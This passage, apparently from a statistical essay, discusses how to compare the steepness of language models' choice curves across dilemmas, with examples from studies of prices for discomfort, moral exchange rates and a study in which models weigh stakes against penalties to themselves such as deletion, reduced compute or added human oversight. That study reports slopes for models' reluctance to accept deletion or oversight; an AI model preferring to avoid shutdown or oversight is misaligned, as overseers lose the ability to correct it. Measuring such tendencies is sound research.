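GPT-4o and GPT-5 read the same prompt about deletion, so each rank at least had the same description for both. Sonnet's curve in the first table is about oversight, and one more rank of oversight isn't the same quantity as one more rank of deletion risk. It is therefore unclear whether 0.43 and 0.37 are similar in any useful sense.

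The problem is more obvious with dollars and lives. The gradual model has a slope of 0.5 per thousand dollars in the dilemma about the secret. Suppose it also has a slope of 0.5 per life in a dilemma where breaking a confidence would save x people. The two numbers match only because the researcher counted money in thousands and people one by one.

One remedy is to fit the curve to the logarithm of the stake. The slope is then the change in log-odds when the stake grows by a given factor, such as a doubling, and does not depend on whether the researcher counts dollars or thousands of dollars. Near the midpoint this slope is about k × μ, which is 2.5 for the money dilemma. If the midpoint of the other dilemma is 40 people, its log slope is 20, eight times as steep. A 10% increase in the stake from the midpoint raises the share of "break" from 50% to 56% for money and from 50% to 88% for lives.

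Using log stakes means treating equal proportional changes as equivalent, so that going from 40 to 44 people matches going from $5,000 to $5,500. This requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, and rank 8 in the points game isn't known to be twice as bad as rank 4. A stake of zero also has no logarithm, so the control condition would drop out of the fit.

Another option is to measure every dilemma on the model's own rating scale, as Huang does with the width s. This puts dollars and lives on one axis, but it assumes that a difference of 0.1 in rated acceptability means the same thing everywhere. Huang warns that coherent ratings don't establish shared units across models.

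Some models in that study spread their ratings much more widely than others, which may explain some differences in width. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning has a width of 0.14 and GPT-5.5 at high effort has a width of 0.27, so by width alone Haiku is about twice as decisive. The standard deviation of their ratings across the 18 dilemmas was 0.37 for Haiku and 0.62 for GPT-5.5. Dividing each width by that spread gives 0.38 and 0.44, which removes most of the difference. This correction assumes that the two models have equally strong leanings on the dilemmas and differ only in how they use the scale. If GPT-5.5 has stronger leanings, the original widths are the better comparison.

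Researchers can also express a shift relative to the width. Huang's pull m and width s have the same unit, so their ratio m/s is unitless. It equals the shift in log-odds that one form of the question causes. In a stake experiment, the equivalent is the slope times the distance that the midpoint moves. If reversing the order of the answers moves the midpoint by $2,000, the shift is 1 for the gradual model and 10 for the abrupt one, and either number could be compared with one from an experiment whose stakes are lives. The calculation assumes that the new wording shifts the whole curve without changing its steepness. A large m/s can come from a strong pull or a narrow width, so the ratio doesn't measure either one alone.

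### What prices and exchange rates leave out

Many studies of value trade-offs publish only a price, which is the midpoint of a choice curve. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide for a user whether to accept money in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or getting an electric shock. The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with five answers per offer. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and published the reward at which each model accepts half the time.

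For a shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, the price is €1.07 for Llama 3.3 70B and €1.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These prices are close on a scale that spans a factor of 10,000. Yet Cedro and colleagues describe Llama's decision boundary for pain as clear and Gemini's responses as noisy. A user could predict Llama's response to most offers but would have much more trouble predicting Gemini's, and this difference can't be seen from the prices alone.

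The margins of error give some indication of the slope. A steep curve has few offers with mixed answers, so the data locate its midpoint more precisely. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait is €5.32, about 6% of the price. For the shock, it is about 20% of the €148.74 price. With the same number of offers and answers, this suggests that GPT-4o's curve is several times shallower for pain than for waiting. This inference is rough because the answers may not follow a logistic curve. Some models tend to turn down round sums such as €10 or €100, and those refusals could make the fitted slope too shallow.

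In this study, though, midpoints already separate most of the models. The price of an hour's wait ranges from €0.20 for Gemini to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices also depend heavily on the prompt. Mixtral's price for the same wait is €0.55 when it reasons first and €31.98 when the appointment is with a general practitioner, so two models that share a midpoint under one wording may have very different midpoints under another.

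Exchange rates between two values lose the slope for a simple algebraic reason. Suppose that the researcher varies the seriousness of the secret, y, on a scale from 0 to 10, along with the loss, x. Then

log-odds of "break" = (w_x·x − w_y·y)/b

where w_x and w_y are the weights and b is the noise. The fitted coefficients are w_x/b and w_y/b. Dividing one by the other gives w_y/w_x, the number of thousands of dollars that one point of seriousness is worth, and b cancels. A model with coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and a model with coefficients of 5 and 10 both value a point of seriousness at $2,000. The second is ten times as steep in both stakes.

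The cancellation is often welcome, but it means that a table of exchange rates can't show how reliably a model acts on them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, provide an example. They repeatedly asked ten models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. From the choices they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For each pair of moral concerns, such as loyalty and care, they then fitted

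rating = α + β_A·i + β_B·j

where i and j are the intensities of the two acts, from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue. The exchange rate is β_A/β_B. One step of loyalty came out as worth 1.57 steps of care.

Here too, a step of intensity isn't the same size for every concern. The minor virtue for sanctity was volunteering to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic, while for authority it was enforcing a rule. Zhang and colleagues call the rates exploratory and note that they depend on the acts chosen. The rates also don't multiply consistently, as they would under a single set of weights with equal steps. Going from loyalty to care and from care to fairness gives 1.57 × 0.66 ≈ 1.04 steps of fairness per step of loyalty, but the direct estimate is 1.37.

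The slope can't be recovered from the Elo ratings in this design, even though a gap in Elo corresponds to a probability of winning. Every person described by two acts started at 1,000 points and took part in 15 comparisons. Someone who won all 15 against equally rated opponents would gain 240 points, which corresponds to only an 80% chance of beating a person still rated 1,000, even if the model would choose the winner every time. The models also judged each pair of two-act descriptions only once, so there is no way to tell from the data whether they would have repeated their choices.

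In the main finding, the models rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong 35 points higher on average than a person with two minor virtues, although the separate ratings of each person's acts added up to nearly the same total. All ten models rated the same person higher in each of five such comparisons, while 25 human participants chose that person only 62% of the time. The models clearly agree on the direction, but their ratings don't show how firm each model's preference is, since a model with these ratings might choose that person 60% of the time or 99%.

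### Predicting choices on new dilemmas

If the slope captures something stable about a model, it should help predict the model's choices on dilemmas that were not used in the fit. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, using ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI. Huang predicted the choices using only the new ratings and the values of m and s from the original dilemmas, and fixed these predictions before decoding any of the forced-choice answers.

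Huang predicted two average gaps in the share of cost-benefit verdicts, one due to the answer word ("yes" or "no") and one due to its printed position. The simplest alternative prediction is that the averages from the original dilemmas will stay the same.

| Cause of the gap | Predicted from m and s | Old average carried over | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Printed position | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

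The fitted curve did better on the answer word, and the old average did better on position. For individual dilemmas, predicted and observed gaps correlated at only 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for position, so the averages were close partly because errors canceled out.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against the curve than they seem, because the curve predicted little variation across these dilemmas. All ten were fairly close to balanced, with stances between −0.45 and +0.53. Over that range, with the values fitted to the main set of 18 dilemmas (m = −0.42 and s = 0.375), the predicted gap for the answer word varies only from about −0.50 to −0.35. Small rating errors or peculiarities of individual dilemmas could easily hide so small a variation.

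For the same reason, the test doesn't provide much evidence about the width. On an exactly balanced dilemma, the gap depends only on the ratio m/s, so halving both values changes nothing. But at a stance of 0.8, Haiku's values predict a gap of −0.23, and values half as large predict −0.04. When Huang refitted the curve to the new dilemmas, the ratio for the answer word barely changed, from −1.11 to −1.12, but the fit gave imprecise estimates of m and s separately. A set that included lopsided dilemmas would test the width properly, and the old average would be less likely to succeed on it by luck.

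### A trait of the model, the dilemma or the combination

Calling a model decisive implies that its slopes are steep in general. The slope could instead belong mainly to the pair of values in conflict, with every model abrupt about some trade-offs and gradual about others, or it could depend on the particular combination. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can split up the variation in slopes:

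ln k = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the value pair + effect of the combination + error

Switching a dilemma's units from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies every model's slope on that dilemma by 1,000, which adds the same constant to the logarithm of each slope. This changes only the effect of the value pair. As long as all the models face the same stakes, the effects of the model and of the combination of model and value pair don't depend on the units, so testing whether decisiveness is a trait of the model doesn't require a common scale.

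The study by Mikaelson and colleagues has three models with midpoints inside the tested range for the same four penalties.

| Penalty | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted capabilities | 0.73 | 0.72 | 2.77 |
| Reduced computing capacity | 1.79 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Human oversight | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Deletion | 0.95 | 1.72 | over 5.6 |

Sonnet's answers on deletion are separated, so we have only a lower bound for its slope there. With 5.6 as a stand-in for that slope, the model accounts for 22% of the variation in the log slopes, the penalty for 46%, and the interaction between the two, together with error, for 32%. With 50, the figures are 24%, 40% and 36%.

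Sonnet is the steepest of the three on two penalties, but GPT-4o is steepest on the other two. In a table this small, the model would account for 18% of the variation on average even if the slopes were random, so 22% is very weak evidence of a trait of the model. Chance variation in the answers can't explain much of the remaining 32%, since the standard errors of the finite slopes are only about 8% to 13% of their values. Poor fits could explain more of it, because most of these transitions are unstable, and each penalty had only one wording.

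The preference-training account predicts that if the starting model's slope is small, the trained slope is roughly k_h/η, and its logarithm is roughly ln k_h − ln η. The raters' slope k_h depends on the dilemma, and the KL weight η depends on the model. If all developers had similar raters, the combination of model and dilemma would therefore have almost no effect on the logarithm beyond their separate effects. A large combination effect that held up in better data would mean that raters differ between developers, that the reward models learned different things from them, or that something other than this kind of sharpening sets the slope.

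Huang's data can't show whether the width changes from one dilemma to another, because each configuration's width comes from one curve fitted across all 18 dilemmas, which assumes that the width is the same for all of them. The fits for the answer word and for printed position usually give similar widths, such as 0.218 and 0.217 for GPT-5.5 without reasoning. But both fits use the same answers, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

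Huang repeated the measurement for three configurations, rewriting the whole question instead of a single verb. For GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, the width in the position fit rose from 0.23 to 0.38, a larger change than chance would explain. For Haiku it rose from 0.39 to 0.56, but the interval for the difference, −0.07 to +0.46, includes both no change and more than a doubling. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* also provides some evidence against a trait, since its slopes were not stable across tasks. And because reasoning more than halves the width in some Claude models, any trait would have to belong to a model at a particular reasoning setting.

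A proper test would give ten models the same twelve dilemmas, each in two separate sets of five wordings. With eleven stakes and 50 answers at each, this would take 660,000 answers, about half as many as Huang collected. The researcher would fit a curve to every wording and average the logarithms of the slopes within each set, giving two independent estimates for each model on each dilemma. If the two estimates barely correlate, the slope isn't reliable enough to describe anything. If they agree well, the researcher can subtract the variation due to error and divide the rest among model, dilemma and their combination. Separated curves would first need to be measured again at more closely spaced stakes, because leaving them out would remove the steepest slopes and make the models look more alike than they are.
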